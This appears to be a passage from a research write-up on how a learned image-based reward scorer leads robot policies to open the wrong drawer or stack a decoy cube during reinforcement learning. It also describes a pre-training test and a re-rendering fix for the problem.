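The rise of 1.6 points could be due to chance. With either image-based scorer, a designer who tracked only the success rate would have seen it improve. If the true reward were success alone, this wouldn't count as reward hacking under the definition that Laidlaw and colleagues use for traffic, because the trained policy does better than the one it started from. It would count if opening the wrong drawer did enough harm.

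Testing the scorer's accuracy beforehand wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Given one success and one failure by the initial policy, Robometer scored the success higher about 85% of the time. But when the failure was a wrong drawer, this fell to about 54%, close to guessing. Most failures were attempts that achieved little, which were easy to recognise and raised the overall figure. An extra camera seems unlikely to fix this. When the instruction named the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores for opening the middle one, so its error was in matching the words to the right drawer.

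Wrong-drawer attempts became more common even though they scored slightly lower on average than successes (0.61 versus 0.64). Training shifts a policy away from low-scoring attempts. If training maximises reward minus β times a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, the optimal policy gives each attempt a probability proportional to its initial probability times e^(score/β).

The average score over all attempts was 0.32, which implies an average of about 0.18 for attempts that opened neither drawer far enough. If β is 0.5 and every attempt receives the average score for its outcome, success rises from 17% to about 30%, wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to about 23%, and the remaining failures become less common. A stronger penalty makes both increases smaller, but wrong-drawer failures still rise along with success.

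A designer can therefore run a test before training by scoring a few hundred attempts by the initial policy and checking whether the wrong-object attempts score higher on average than the attempts they could replace. In the drawer task, they could replace any attempt, so the comparison is with all attempts. In a second task, the policy had to stack a red cube that was beside a similar decoy. The initial policy chose a cube by its position, so stacking the decoy mainly replaced stacking the red cube.

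Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. With the decoy in that position, training raised wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. With the cubes swapped, training with the same preference eliminated wrong stacks and raised success to 88%. The test predicted the direction correctly in all nine studies where Luo, Xu and colleagues applied it, and they made seven of the predictions before training. The test needs a label for each attempt, but a person can supply these by watching 120 to 512 videos, far fewer than the 5,040 attempts in one training run.

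After each attempt, the repair uses the simulator to return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and render the images again for the same scorer. A wrong drawer that was opened then appears closed, so opening it adds no reward. With this reward, success on the drawer task rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.9, about the same as with the simulator's own record. Cancelling the reward whenever another object moved didn't work, because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

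The policies behaved similarly on a real robot, where they needed no re-rendering because their training was finished. In 120 trials for each reward, policies trained with ordinary Robometer scores opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, while those trained with the re-rendered scores did so in 10.8%. Both opened the right drawer in about 18% of trials.
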